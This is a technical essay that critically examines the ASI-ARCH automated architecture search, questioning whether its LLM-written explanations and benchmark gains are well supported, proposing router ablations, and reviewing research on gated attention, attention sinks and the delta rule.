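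After about 900 designs, the fitness score levelled off while losses and benchmark scores kept improving. Xu and colleagues intended the judge's growing influence to steer the search towards more principled and varied designs, and they cite the steady rise in the judge's ratings throughout the search as evidence that it did. But any search that selects for high ratings will tend to raise them, whether or not the designs become more principled.

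The judge has to assess elegance and novelty by reading, so late in the search a design that reads well has an advantage over one that performs equally well but reads badly. This is a reasonable way to choose between layers, since simple code has value in itself, but it affects how much one should trust the reasons. After hundreds of rounds of selection for designs that one language model rates as elegant, it is not surprising if another language model, or a person, rates the surviving designs as well thought out. That rating is weaker evidence than it would be for a design that had not been selected this way.

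### What the human authors claim and what they tested

Xu and colleagues state that they wrote the manuscript themselves and used language models only for formatting, so the explanations in the paper come from people. They claim that the system improves by comparing related designs and "understanding *why* certain designs succeed", and that it produces insights beyond those in any single paper.

Most of their experiments test something else. They ran a shortened version of the search twice with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best designs scored 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3 (the fitness score before dividing by three). When they replaced the human-chosen paper summaries with a set that GPT-5.5 assembled, the score was 2.55. They also compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary search program. ASI-ARCH produced a usable design in 37.4% of its attempts,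 compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve.

These results show that the search is fairly repeatable and that its procedure suits the task. They provide little evidence about understanding, because a search can succeed by trying many changes and keeping the ones that score well, even if every explanation is wrong. The comparison with OpenEvolve also changes the whole system at once. A more direct test would run ASI-ARCH with the Analyst's explanations shuffled among the designs and the scores unchanged. If the search did just as well, the explanations would not be contributing. Xu and colleagues report no such run, and no experiment that removes a single component from any of the five finalists.

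In the most relevant experiment, a test of transfer, ASI-ARCH summarised the common features of the 105 selected designs as a set of rules, mostly about routing, gating and stability. It then used those rules to modify three human-designed models that don't use the delta rule.

| Model (340 million parameters) | Gain in average accuracy (points) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
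| GLA | 2.05 | 45.55 | 47.60 |
| Mamba2 | 0.35 | 47.84 | 48.19 |
| HGRN2 | 0.14 | 47.67 | 47.81 |

The rules also helped other models, which is some evidence that the system learned something general and not just quirks of DeltaNet. However, the gains for Mamba2 and HGRN2 are small, and the table shows the variant chosen from the candidates for each model, which favours lucky results.

Xu and colleagues say that GLA gained more because it is similar to DeltaNet, and that Mamba2 and HGRN2 gained less because they were already highly optimised. Both explanations are plausible, but GLA is the most similar to DeltaNet and also started as the weakest of the three, so the data can't distinguish between them. The modified GLA still scores slightly below the original HGRN2, so the rules may only have given GLA something the other two already had.

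The authors also offer a general explanation for the finalists' success, which is that their routing and gating are more adaptive. The finalists do share this feature, but showing that it explains their success would require knowing how often the failed designs had it. Gating was among the components the system used most often throughout the search, so many failed designs may have had it too.

### Experiments on whether explanations are faithful

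Researchers have studied a related problem with language models that explain their own answers. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) points out that self-explanations are important to test because they are easy to obtain and often convincing.

Most of the tests change something and run the model again. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) has the model explain its answer by naming the words that mattered most, blanking out those words, or rewriting the sentence so that the answer should change. If a model classifies a film review as positive because of the word "superb", for example, blanking out "superb" should change its answer. The equivalent test for a layer would be to remove the component credited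 in the motivation and retrain the model.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also measures how small the model's edit is. Rewriting an entire review will probably change the verdict without showing which words mattered. Similarly, a design with five changes won't show which one helped. The study separately measures whether the edited words match those that human annotators marked as relevant. Agreement alone would be a poor test, because an explanation can match human judgement and still be wrong about the model.

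*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test in which the model edits an explanation to support a different answer and leaves the question unchanged. The explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that answer when given the edited version. This test doesn't work for a layer, which trains in exactly the same way whatever motivation is written for it, because training never uses the text. The test would make sense only for a system that writes the reason first and then writes the code from it.

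*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a second model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. The second model sees the original question and answer, and makes its predictions with or without the explanation. In a hypothetical case, if it were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the explanation would have improved its accuracy by eight percentage points. The paper argues that explanations do help, so it would be a mistake to dismiss everything a model writes about itself.

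These experiments have limited bearing on ASI-ARCH because they test what a model says about its own decisions, whereas a motivation is mostly a claim about a different network that hasn't yet been trained. Even perfectly faithful explanations would not show that a language model understands the layers it designs. It could add a minimum weight because a paper summary recommended it, report this truthfully, and be wrong that the minimum weight helps. It could also add one out of habit and then invent a reason that happens to be right.

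However, the prediction test can be adapted by showing a model the code for two related designs and asking which reached the lower loss, both with and without the motivations. ASI-ARCH already has results for 1,773 designs, so this would need no new training runs. If the motivations did not improve the predictions, they would contain no usable information about performance beyond what is in the code. The same test would work for the Analyst's explanations if any mention of the results were removed first.

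### How other systems record their reasons

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes a system called Genesys that works in the opposite order from ASI-ARCH. One agent writes a research proposal, and another reviews and scores it. Other agents write the code only if the score is high enough, and an observer then checks, among other things, whether the code follows the proposal. This addresses the mismatch between description and code that led Xu and colleagues to have one agent write both.

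Genesys also records its changes more precisely. It represents each layer as a tree of named units. About 75% of its steps modify part of one parent's tree, 20% combine two parents, and 5% start from scratch. Readers can therefore usually see where a design differs from its parent, although a new unit can itself contain several new parts. This makes comparing related designs closer to a real ablation than it is in ASI-ARCH. However, Cheng and colleagues ran their ablations on the search itself. Over the first 300 designs, average performance rose by 4.10 points with the full system, by 3.37 without access to research papers, and by 2.20 without experimental results. Experimental results clearly helped the search, but this doesn't show whether the reasons in the proposals were correct.

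Cheng and colleagues adapted the stated reasons for the top five designs from the documents Genesys produced, and these reasons vary a good deal in how testable they are. VQH has a hierarchical memory meant to improve "contextual understanding", which almost no result could contradict. HMamba, a variant of Mamba2, is meant to handle long-range dependencies better. That could be tested, since its advantage should grow with the distance between related words. But the reported benchmarks consist largely of single sentences and short passages. HMamba averaged 60.61 on them against 61.45 for Mamba2, but neither a lower nor a higher score would be much evidence about how it handles long-range dependencies. Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how intelligible the designs are.

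*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems whose designs differ in how hard they are to explain. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents search over arrangements of basic building blocks, test small models, and extrapolate the best designs to larger sizes. Because each design is an arrangement of known parts, it is easy to swap two of them and train again. In AIRA-Design, 20 agents write new attention mechanisms, which are as hard to explain as ASI-ARCH's designs. The main evidence for both systems is performance, which supports the designs but doesn't test any explanation of why they work. One AIRA-Compose design beat Llama 3.2, a human-designed model, by 2.4% in accuracy, and attention mechanisms from AIRA-Design came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two long-text tasks.

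Research on image recognition offers simple ways to keep better records. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) includes a log of numbered hypotheses. Each hypothesis is one named change, listed with the resulting difference in accuracy and the decision to keep or discard it. One new form of attention raised accuracy by 0.14 points, and the agent kept it. The agent then tried stacking the module, which lowered accuracy by 0.04 points, and discarded that change. Differences this small may be due to chance, but the log links each one to a known change.

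*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) goes further by requiring testable hypotheses about why each design should work, with at most two new ones per design. A limit like this keeps the compute needed for testing low. ASI-ARCH's small training runs took under six GPU-hours each on average, so two ablations for each of the 105 selected designs would have taken about 1,200 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 20,000 for the whole project.

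## Benchmark results and what they say about the cause of the gains

We need to explain why gated routing works only if the designs are better by more than chance would produce. In the largest test, Xu and colleagues trained the five ASI-ARCH finalists and several human designs, including DeltaNet and Mamba2, with 1.3 billion parameters each. The best finalist's average accuracy was 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet's, while Mamba2's was 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet's. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tasks that the search had used to develop its designs, and by 0.29 points on new tasks.

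Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) repeat the figure of 0.97 in *ASI-Evolve* and call it nearly triple the gain from recent human-designed improvements. The ratio is right for these runs (0.97 divided by 0.34 is 2.9), but it isn't stable. In the first version of the ASI-ARCH paper, Liu, Nan and colleagues compared the finalists with the same human designs at 340 million parameters. The best finalist led DeltaNet by 1.97 points and Mamba2 led it by 1.30, a ratio of only 1.5. The ratio at the larger size is very uncertain because Mamba2's lead, the number being divided by, is small and uncertain. If Mamba2's true lead there were 0.1 points, the same 0.97 would be nearly ten times the human gain.

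### The scores at 340 million parameters

The 340-million-parameter models were trained on 15 billion tokens. Their full scores show where the gains come from. LAMBADA, in the third column, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The last column leaves out BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

| Model | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Average accuracy, eight tasks (%) | Average without BoolQ (%) |
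|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 27.41 | 42.08 | 46.54 | 45.72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.62 | 38.69 | 47.32 | 45.50 |
| Mamba2 | 27.08 | 40.09 | 47.84 | 46.21 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 26.76 | 37.40 | 48.51 | 46.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 26.80 | 36.58 | 48.34 | 46.64 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 26.37 | 33.44 | 48.29 | 46.73 |
| HierGateNet | 26.56 | 36.83 | 48.24 | 46.79 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 26.62 | 38.31 | 48.18 | 46.42 |

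BoolQ accounts for about half of the finalists' lead over DeltaNet. Without BoolQ, the lead falls from 1.8 points to just under 1. DeltaNet scored 52.2% on BoolQ, and the other seven models scored between 58.4% and 60.6%. About 62% of the correct answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would beat all eight models. DeltaNet's low score may mean only that it answered "no" more often.

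WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, has a similar problem. Guessing gets 50%, while DeltaNet got 50.8% and PathGateFusionNet got 53.9%. Together, BoolQ and WinoGrande account for 1.43 of the 1.97 points by which PathGateFusionNet beat DeltaNet. The other six tasks account for about half a point, most of it from LAMBADA.

The ranking of the two human designs, both well studied, can depend on one or two tasks. Gated DeltaNet's average is 0.8 points above DeltaNet's with BoolQ included and 0.2 points below without it. At 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet's average is 0.58 points below DeltaNet's, but it leads by about 0.29 points without BoolQ and QA4MRE, a small reading comprehension test. One or two tasks could therefore also produce or hide a lead of 0.3 points for a new layer.

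### How much of a difference is chance

A test score is an estimate based on a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

sqrt(p (1 - p) / n)

which is roughly how far the score would typically move if the model faced a different set of questions of the same kind. The QA4MRE scores fit a test of 120 questions. With 40% correct, the standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 120, or about 4.5 points. A single question is worth 0.83 points. In an average over ten tasks, an error of 4.5 points on one of them would move the average by 0.45 points, more than the finalists' whole lead on the new tasks.

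The eight tasks at 340 million parameters are larger, with between 1,172 and 10,042 questions each. Combining their errors gives a standard error of about 0.37 points for each model's average and about 0.52 for the difference between two models. The second figure is somewhat too high because all the models answer the same questions, so some of the sampling error cancels. It also omits variation between training runs, since a layer trained twice from different random starting values won't reach exactly the same score.

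By this measure, chance in the choice of questions would not easily explain the finalists' lead over DeltaNet, although BoolQ inflates that lead. The average finalist is 0.47 points ahead of Mamba2, which is less than one standard error for a comparison of two models, so chance could easily explain that lead. The five finalists are within 0.33 points of each other, so their order is almost no evidence that one is better than another.

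Perplexity is a steadier measure than accuracy because it uses the probability that a model gave to each correct token, so it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. All five finalists have lower perplexity than all three human designs on both texts. On Wikipedia, their perplexity is 2% to 4% below DeltaNet's. I would put more weight on these results than on any of the accuracy scores as evidence that the finalists learned to predict text somewhat better in these runs. PathGateFusionNet, which has the highest accuracy, ranks only fourth of the five on perplexity for both texts.

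Even the perplexity results may not hold with longer training. Gated DeltaNet does slightly worse than DeltaNet on Wikipedia here, but when Yang and colleagues trained both at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was 7% lower. Either the decay gate only helps with a bigger model or more training, or some detail of the setup here kept it from helping. The finalists' relative perplexities could likewise improve or worsen in a larger or longer run.

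### Small models as a guide to larger ones

ASI-ARCH chose its designs mostly on the results of models with 20 million parameters. At that size, HyenaMAFR had the highest test score of the selected designs, 4.09 points above Gated DeltaNet. At 340 million parameters, its lead over Gated DeltaNet was 1.28 points, and more than 60 of the other selected designs scored higher. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter's lead over Gated DeltaNet grew from 0.43 points at the smaller size to 2.48 at the larger, where it was the highest of the selected designs.

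These two are typical. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. Across 100 of the selected designs, the rank correlation between test scores at the two sizes is about -0.06, so the small models' scores didn't help predict which of these designs would score best at the larger size. For training loss, it is about 0.43. Both figures probably understate the relation across the whole search, because the designs in the table had already passed filters at both sizes, and removing the weak ones makes the rest harder to rank.

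The small models' weak performance helps explain the poor agreement. Guessing on all seven tasks in the test score would give about 36.9%, while DeltaNet got 36.2% and Gated DeltaNet 36.6%. With 500 questions per task, the standard error of each average is about 0.8 points. If all 1,773 designs were exactly as good as Gated DeltaNet and their errors were independent, the luckiest would still finish about 2.7 points ahead, two thirds of HyenaMAFR's lead.

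In training loss, by contrast, most of the selected designs were between 0.07 and 0.26 lower than Gated DeltaNet. A difference of about 0.01 between two small models means little, since Gated DeltaNet's lead over DeltaNet wavered during training and DeltaNet was briefly ahead by 0.009. But chance can't plausibly explain improvements as large as 0.07 or more in so many designs.

But nearly all of these leads shrink as the models grow. ContentSharpRouter's loss was 0.255 below Gated DeltaNet's at the small size and 0.054 below at the larger one. For FusionGatedFIRNet, the figures are 0.145 and 0.072. Gated DeltaNet's lead over DeltaNet grew over the same range, from 0.007 to 0.029. The extra paths may supply something, such as local word patterns, that a larger DeltaNet learns without them, or the added parameters may matter more in a small network.

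AdaptiveTokenRouter and HybridFlowNet have identical losses to four decimal places at both model sizes, but their test scores at 340 million parameters are 42.56 and 44.25. Someone may have copied the losses into the wrong row. If the losses are right and the two programs are the same, the test score of a single design can vary by 1.69 points.

### What else could have caused the gains

The finalists differ from DeltaNet in more ways than gated routing. They also have more paths and probably more parameters, need more computation per token, and come from a search that tried well over a thousand designs. Each of these differences could lower the loss even if the router did nothing useful.

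The label "340 million parameters" describes the baseline, and most designs in the search were probably larger. Liu, Nan and colleagues dropped the largest designs, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues give a parameter count for any finalist.

Their loss figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra parameters could lower the loss. DeltaNet's loss fell by 1.07 between 20 million and 340 million parameters, a 17-fold increase. If the loss fell by the same amount each time the model grew by a given percentage, 30% more parameters would lower it by about 0.10. The selected designs beat DeltaNet by 0.04 to 0.11 at the larger size. The estimate is surely too high, since extra parameters help less as a model grows if the amount of training text stays fixed. But even a reduction of 0.05 would be enough to explain many of the gains.

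Xu and colleagues found that the finalists trained 18% to 32% slower than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory at the peak. DeltaNet could therefore train on at least 18% more text in the same time. Comparing models trained on equal amounts of text shows which layer learns more from each token, but someone with a fixed budget would rather know which is better after equal training time, and nobody has published that comparison for the finalists. Some of the slowdown may be avoidable, because Liu, Nan and colleagues did not write the specialised low-level code that makes established layers fast. The extra memory is harder to avoid, because training normally has to keep each path's output until it computes the gradients.

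DeltaNet already has short convolutions, so their presence alone cannot explain the gains. In the new designs, though, the convolutions have their own paths, so local patterns can reach the output without passing through the memory. That could be a real improvement that has little to do with the gates. Liu, Nan and colleagues credit the paths at least as much as the router when they discuss StreamAwareRouter, which adds convolutions of several lengths and a copying path. They conclude that researchers should mix several ways of combining tokens in one layer.

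FusionGatedFIRNet has the lowest perplexity of the five finalists on both texts. Its retention parameter adds another possible cause, so its advantage over the others could come from the decay, the independent sigmoid gates, the paths or some combination of these.

Keeping the best of many noisy results exaggerates how good they are. Training the winners again removes the luck of the original training run, but if the later tests use the same tasks, it does not fully remove the luck of which questions were on them. This may partly explain why the finalists' lead at 1.3 billion parameters is 0.77 points on the development tasks and 0.29 on new ones. The new tasks may also be noisier or less suited to these designs, so the drop does not prove overfitting. Still, 0.29 is the better estimate of the lead on a task that played no part in the search.

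The selection also used a language model's ratings. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a LessWrong post that moderators marked as being of insufficient quality, fairly objects that there is no evidence of how well calibrated those ratings are or whether different raters would agree. Bad ratings could have misdirected the search, but they could not have lowered the finalists' perplexity.

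Liu, Nan and colleagues also plot the number of state-of-the-art designs against computing time, and call the resulting straight line a scaling law for scientific discovery. A search with a constant success rate would give the same line. About one in four of the designs they trained at the larger size met that standard, and if that rate holds, doubling the attempts will double the successes, whether the designs succeed because of their routers, their extra parameters or luck.

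### The authors' checks

The strongest reply to these doubts is that the finalists kept a lead at 1.3 billion parameters. A design that had won in small models only by luck, or by exploiting how those models were scored, would not be expected to keep its lead in larger ones. The larger runs therefore make it more likely that the finalists have some real advantage, but they don't help identify its cause, because the larger models still had the extra paths and any extra parameters.

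Xu and colleagues reran the search twice with another language model, but these reruns did not retest the designs it had already found. Retesting them would have meant training a finalist several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting values of the parameters and other chance features of a run. The researchers report no such repeats. With one run per model, the variation between runs can only be estimated indirectly.

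The transfer test bears more directly on the cause of the gains. Adding the distilled design rules raised GLA's score by 2.05 points, Mamba2's by 0.35 and HGRN2's by 0.14. Mamba2's starting score of 47.84 is the same as in the eight-task comparison, so a standard error of about half a point is a sensible guide. The gains for Mamba2 and HGRN2 are then well within the range of chance, while GLA's is about four standard errors and probably real. It would be useful to know how much of GLA's gain came from BoolQ, where a rise of eight points adds a full point to the average. Because the researchers applied the rules together, the test can't show which of them mattered, even if GLA's gain is real.

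No independent group appears to have retrained the finalists and published the results. *ASI-Evolve* shares much of its team with the original project and presents the same architecture result, so it doesn't count as a replication. Liu and colleagues, who built the system behind Context-First DeltaNet, mention ASI-ARCH's claim that discoveries grow with compute when discussing earlier work, but they do not test it. Since the code for the selected designs is public, the main obstacle to replication is the cost of the training runs.

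### An ablation for the router

Testing whether the router causes the gains requires keeping the same paths and changing only how the layer weights them. Comparing the following five versions would distinguish between most of the explanations.

| Version | Paths | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | All | The router computes them for each token |
| Fixed equal weights | All | The same for every path and token |
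| Learned constant weights | All | Each head learns one weight per path and uses it for every token |
| Shuffled gates | All | Each token receives gates computed from a different text |
| Larger DeltaNet | Delta-rule memory only | None |

The larger DeltaNet would have as many parameters as the full design. In the versions with constant weights, the parameters freed from the router should be added to the paths, so that these versions do not score worse just because they are smaller. For a design with independent sigmoid gates, the equal weights should add up to the original gates' average total, so that the experiment does not also change the size of the layer's output.

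Suppose the larger DeltaNet reaches a loss of 3.50 and the full design 3.42. These figures are invented, but the real differences would probably be about this size. If the version with equal weights reaches 3.43, the paths account for seven eighths of the gain and the router for the remaining eighth. If it reaches 3.49, the paths are almost useless unless they are weighted well. In that case, testing a version with learned constant weights would show whether the layer needs a different mixture for each token or just a better mixture for all of them.

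Shuffling the gates is a stricter test of whether the router responds to the right information. It keeps the range of weights the router produces, including any sharp choices, and breaks only the connection between the weights and the token. The shuffled gates have to come from another text, because within one text a token could receive a gate computed from a later token, which would contain information about the words the model is supposed to predict.

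To test whether a network without a router would have done worse, the gates have to be shuffled throughout training. Shuffling them only after training with working gates will almost certainly do damage, because each path has adapted to its usual weight, but this shows only that the trained network relies on its router.

Each version would need several runs, and training loss or perplexity would be a much better measure than accuracy. If runs of the same version have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s√(2/n). Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the router's true effect is 0.3 points. It would take about 22 runs of each version for the effect to be twice its standard error. If loss has a standard deviation of 0.005 and the effect is 0.02, one run of each version would be enough, and three of each would also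 allow a rough check of the variation.

Training all five versions of all five finalists three times each would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the whole project used. This estimate assumes about 25 GPU-hours for each of the 75 models, which is what Liu, Nan and colleagues used per model in their first round of larger training runs. It would then be worth training the full design and the version with equal weights on 15 billion tokens as well, because a router may need more text to learn to choose between its paths than the paths themselves need to train.

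## Theory and controlled experiments on why gates help

Researchers have already run ablations of this kind on a simpler, human-designed gate. It is added to standard softmax attention and controls only one path, so its effect is easier to isolate.

### One gate in five positions

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens, and ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion. The gate multiplies a vector y inside the attention layer by sigmoids computed from a token's vector x:

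y' = y ⊙ σ(Wx)

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Without a gate, the larger model had a perplexity of 6.026. A gate on the keys or on the output of the whole layer hardly changed this (6.016 and 6.017), and a gate on the queries gave 5.981. A gate on the values gave 5.820, and a gate on the output of each head gave 5.761, the best result.

Extra parameters don't explain the gain from gating. Sixteen more query heads added 201 million parameters, as many as the best gate, but lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A single gate per head added just 1.6 million parameters and lowered it to 5.792.

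The gain varies a lot, though. Gating lowered perplexity by 4.4% in the mixture-of-experts model. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, where Qiu and colleagues narrowed other layers to keep the parameter count equal, it lowered perplexity by 0.8% to 3.6% at the learning rates they used for the ungated model.

### Non-linearity

Qiu and colleagues name non-linearity as one reason gates help. An attention head averages the values, then multiplies the result by an output matrix. Averaging is linear, so this matrix and the one that produces the values act like a single matrix, whose rank can't exceed the head's 128 dimensions. A non-linear step between them lets the head compute functions that no single matrix can. This fits the results for the five gate positions, because only the gates on the values and on the head outputs are between the two matrices.

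One experiment tested the idea by putting other non-linear operations in the same place. Normalising each head's output, which adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847, two thirds of the best gate's improvement. SiLU, a common activation function, lowered it only to 5.975.

Two of their other variants fit the explanation badly. One adds a linear function of the current token to each head's output, with no non-linearity, yet it achieved more than half of the gain, reaching 5.882. It may help because it gives the current token its own route to the output matrix, much like the copying path in the ASI-ARCH designs.

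The other variant multiplies each coordinate of the head's output by a learned constant between 0 and 1. It reached a perplexity of 5.917, and Qiu and colleagues say non-linearity is the likely reason. But multiplying by a constant is linear, and rescaling the output matrix would give exactly the same function. So the gate produced 41% of the gain without adding anything to what the layer can compute. It must have changed training, perhaps because every constant starts at 0.5, which initially halves the head's output. Some of the difference could also be luck, since the paper gives one perplexity for each variant.

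*A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) argues mathematically for the non-linear account. It treats attention as a hierarchical mixture of experts and concludes that ungated attention needs exponentially many examples to recover the experts, while gated attention needs only polynomially many. The advantage requires non-linear experts, which result from gating the values or head outputs but not the queries or keys. The theory therefore predicts the correct ranking of gate positions, but it gives no reason to expect a gain from multiplying by constants.

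### Sparse gates and attention sinks

The second cause Qiu and colleagues propose is that the gates are sparse, with most of their values close to 0. The best gate averaged 0.116, so it blocks most of what each head produces. They connect this sparsity to the attention sink, a well-known oddity of trained language models.

A softmax head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant. In that case, trained models usually put the weight on the first token, whose value vector they learn to make small, so the head outputs almost nothing. In the ungated model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average.

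| Variant | Average gate | Attention on first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| Head output, one gate per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| Head output, one gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3 | 5.792 |
| Head output, same gates for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| Values | 0.221 | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| Head output, gates kept above 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1 | 5.900 |
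| Head output, learned constants | 0.335 | 36.4 | 5.917 |

The comparison between the best gate and the learned constants is the cleanest in the table, and it shows that about 59% of the gain depends on the gate changing with the input. The evidence for sparsity is less clean. Keeping the gates above 0.5 removed about half of the gain, but it also halved the range over which they could respond to a token, so the loss may have come from weaker responses.

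Variants with smaller attention sinks mostly have lower perplexity, but this is only a correlation, because no variant changes the sink alone. Two variants also kept most of the gain despite a large sink. In one of them, all heads shared the same gates and the first token still received 30.1% of the attention, yet the model achieved 85% of the best gate's improvement.

Removing sinks may matter more for long texts. The gated and ungated models had similar scores on a long-text benchmark (79.8 and 79.5 at 32,000 tokens) up to the length used in the last stage of training, 32,000 tokens. After the researchers stretched the models' position signals to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model depends on its sinks, which can't adapt to the stretched signals, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

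Their explanation of training stability is also incomplete. At a high learning rate, only the ungated model trained badly. Gating reduced the average peak value inside the network from 1,053 to 94, which they suggest is why training became more stable. But when they clipped large values in the ungated model to 300 or 100, it still failed to converge.

### Later experiments on sinks

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. A gate computed from the current token reduced the sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, from 46.0% to 4.5%, but improved perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.0. Replacing the usual gated feed-forward layers with ungated ones raised the sink ratio to 69.3% and left perplexity at 10.1. Training on twice as much text raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and lowered perplexity to 9.5.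 These results suggest that sinks do little harm to next-token prediction.

The reduction in attention sinks is fairly well established, since Qiu et al. and Sun et al. both found it in models they trained separately.

Sinks look more like a workaround than a defect. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form them on certain tasks where the model does nothing until a trigger appears. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to three components, but reports that models lacking any one of the three still form sinks. Training apparently builds sinks from whatever components the model has. A gate gives the head another way to output nothing, so it no longer needs the sink.

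### Separating abstention from filtering

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, argues that earlier studies disagree because a gate on the values does two jobs. One is abstention, which means outputting little when nothing is relevant. The other is filtering, which means weakening particular values that contain irrelevant material. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two values, and their gates are 1 and 0.1. The output is

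0.6 v_1 + 0.04 v_2 = 0.64 (0.94 v_1 + 0.06 v_2)

The gate has shrunk the output to 64% and changed the mixture, so an experiment that only switches the gate on or off measures both effects together.

Wang therefore used a separate mechanism for each job. For abstention, each head gets an imaginary extra key whose value is always zero, so any attention weight on it adds nothing to the output. For filtering, a gate computed from each value scales that value. He trained models of 10 million to 350 million parameters, with three random seeds per variant.

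At 124 million parameters, the filtering gate lowered the loss by 0.0091 (standard error 0.0011). The gated model still put 7.1% of its attention on the first token, slightly more than the ungated model's 6.0%. The extra key reduced that share to 0.5% but lowered the loss by only 0.0052 (standard error 0.0025). So a gate can help without removing the sink, as earlier comparisons had suggested less directly.

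When a model had both mechanisms, filtering accounted for 16% of the improvement at 10 million parameters and about half at the larger sizes. The estimate for the largest models is unreliable because the extra key's benefit there was 0.0271 with one seed and less than 0.003 with each of the other two.

Wang also tested the mechanisms by adding noise to the shortest value vectors. With a moderate amount of noise, the loss rose by 0.110 in the ungated model, 0.021 with the extra key and 0.042 with a gate that shuts out short value vectors. The extra key helped by reducing attention to the noisy values from 36% to 20%. With the gate, attention to them was higher, at 44%, so the gate must have been filtering them. But a gate that filters by length should fail once the noise makes those vectors long, and it did when Wang doubled the noise. The loss then rose by 4.40 with the gate, compared with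 2.63 in the ungated model.

None of Wang's eight variants is the gate that Qiu and colleagues recommend. That gate acts on the head's output after the values are averaged, so it can stop the head from contributing but can't filter one value out of the mixture. Wang's explanation of why this gate works is an inference from related mechanisms in much smaller models.

### The delta rule as a gradient step

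Softmax attention has no fixed-size state, so these experiments can't explain why a delta rule or a decay gate would help a layer that does. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, approach this by treating the state as the solution to a regression problem. Each key is an input, each value is the output to predict from it, and the state S is a matrix of coefficients. The squared error for the current pair is

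L(S) = ½ |v_t - S k_t|²

and its gradient with respect to S is

-(v_t - S k_t) k_t^T

Gradient descent moves S in the opposite direction. One step of size b_t, starting from S_(t-1), gives

S_t = S_(t-1) + b_t (v_t - S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

which is the delta rule. The gate b_t is the step size. Multiplying both sides by k_t also shows what happens to the error for that pair:

v_t - S_t k_t = (1 - b_t |k_t|²) (v_t - S_(t-1) k_t)

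When b = 1, a key of length one eliminates the error, but a key of length two multiplies it by -3, so the step overshoots and the error triples in size. DeltaNets therefore need to control the length of their keys.

The additive rule also takes one gradient step, but on all the pairs together and starting from an empty state. The best possible linear state is

S = (sum of v_i k_i^T) (sum of k_i k_i^T)^(-1)

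when the inverse exists. The additive rule leaves out the second factor, which corrects for overlap between keys. In the earlier example of two keys with a dot product of 0.6, the best state returns both stored values exactly, which neither the delta rule nor the additive rule manages.

The derivation assumes a single step on the newest pair and no further steps on older ones. As Wang and colleagues point out, the delta rule should therefore favour recent pairs even without a decay gate. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) confirms this in a copying task, where a DeltaNet without decay correctly copied 92.9% of the recent items and 87.6% of the older ones.

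The theory only weakly connects regression to language. A model learns its keys, values and queries by being trained to predict the next token, and a state with a smaller squared error doesn't necessarily give better predictions. The framework also derives softmax attention, the additive rule, decay and the delta rule as forms of regression, so calling a layer regression doesn't explain why it beats another. The explanation must lie in how the regressions differ, such as whether they include an intercept, the constant term that becomes important in Context-First DeltaNet.

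### Decay gates as weights on examples

In the same framework, a decay gate gives older pairs less weight. The layer approximately minimises

½ sum of w_i |v_i - S k_i|², with w_i = a_(i+1) × a_(i+2) × ... × a_t

The approximation again leaves out the correction for overlapping keys. If there are fewer pairs than dimensions and the keys are independent, an exact solver could fit every pair perfectly and would not need the weights. Decay is therefore useful to it only when there are too many pairs to fit exactly or when later pairs contradict earlier ones.

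Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, study how these weights help a model learn from examples in its input. Their results concern gated linear attention, the family that *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) named when it replaced a constant decay with one computed from the input. Each prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i) and a final x without its y, which the model has to predict. They prove that one layer can compute

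prediction = x^T P (sum of w_i y_i x_i)

where P is a learned matrix. This is one step of gradient descent on a weighted regression.

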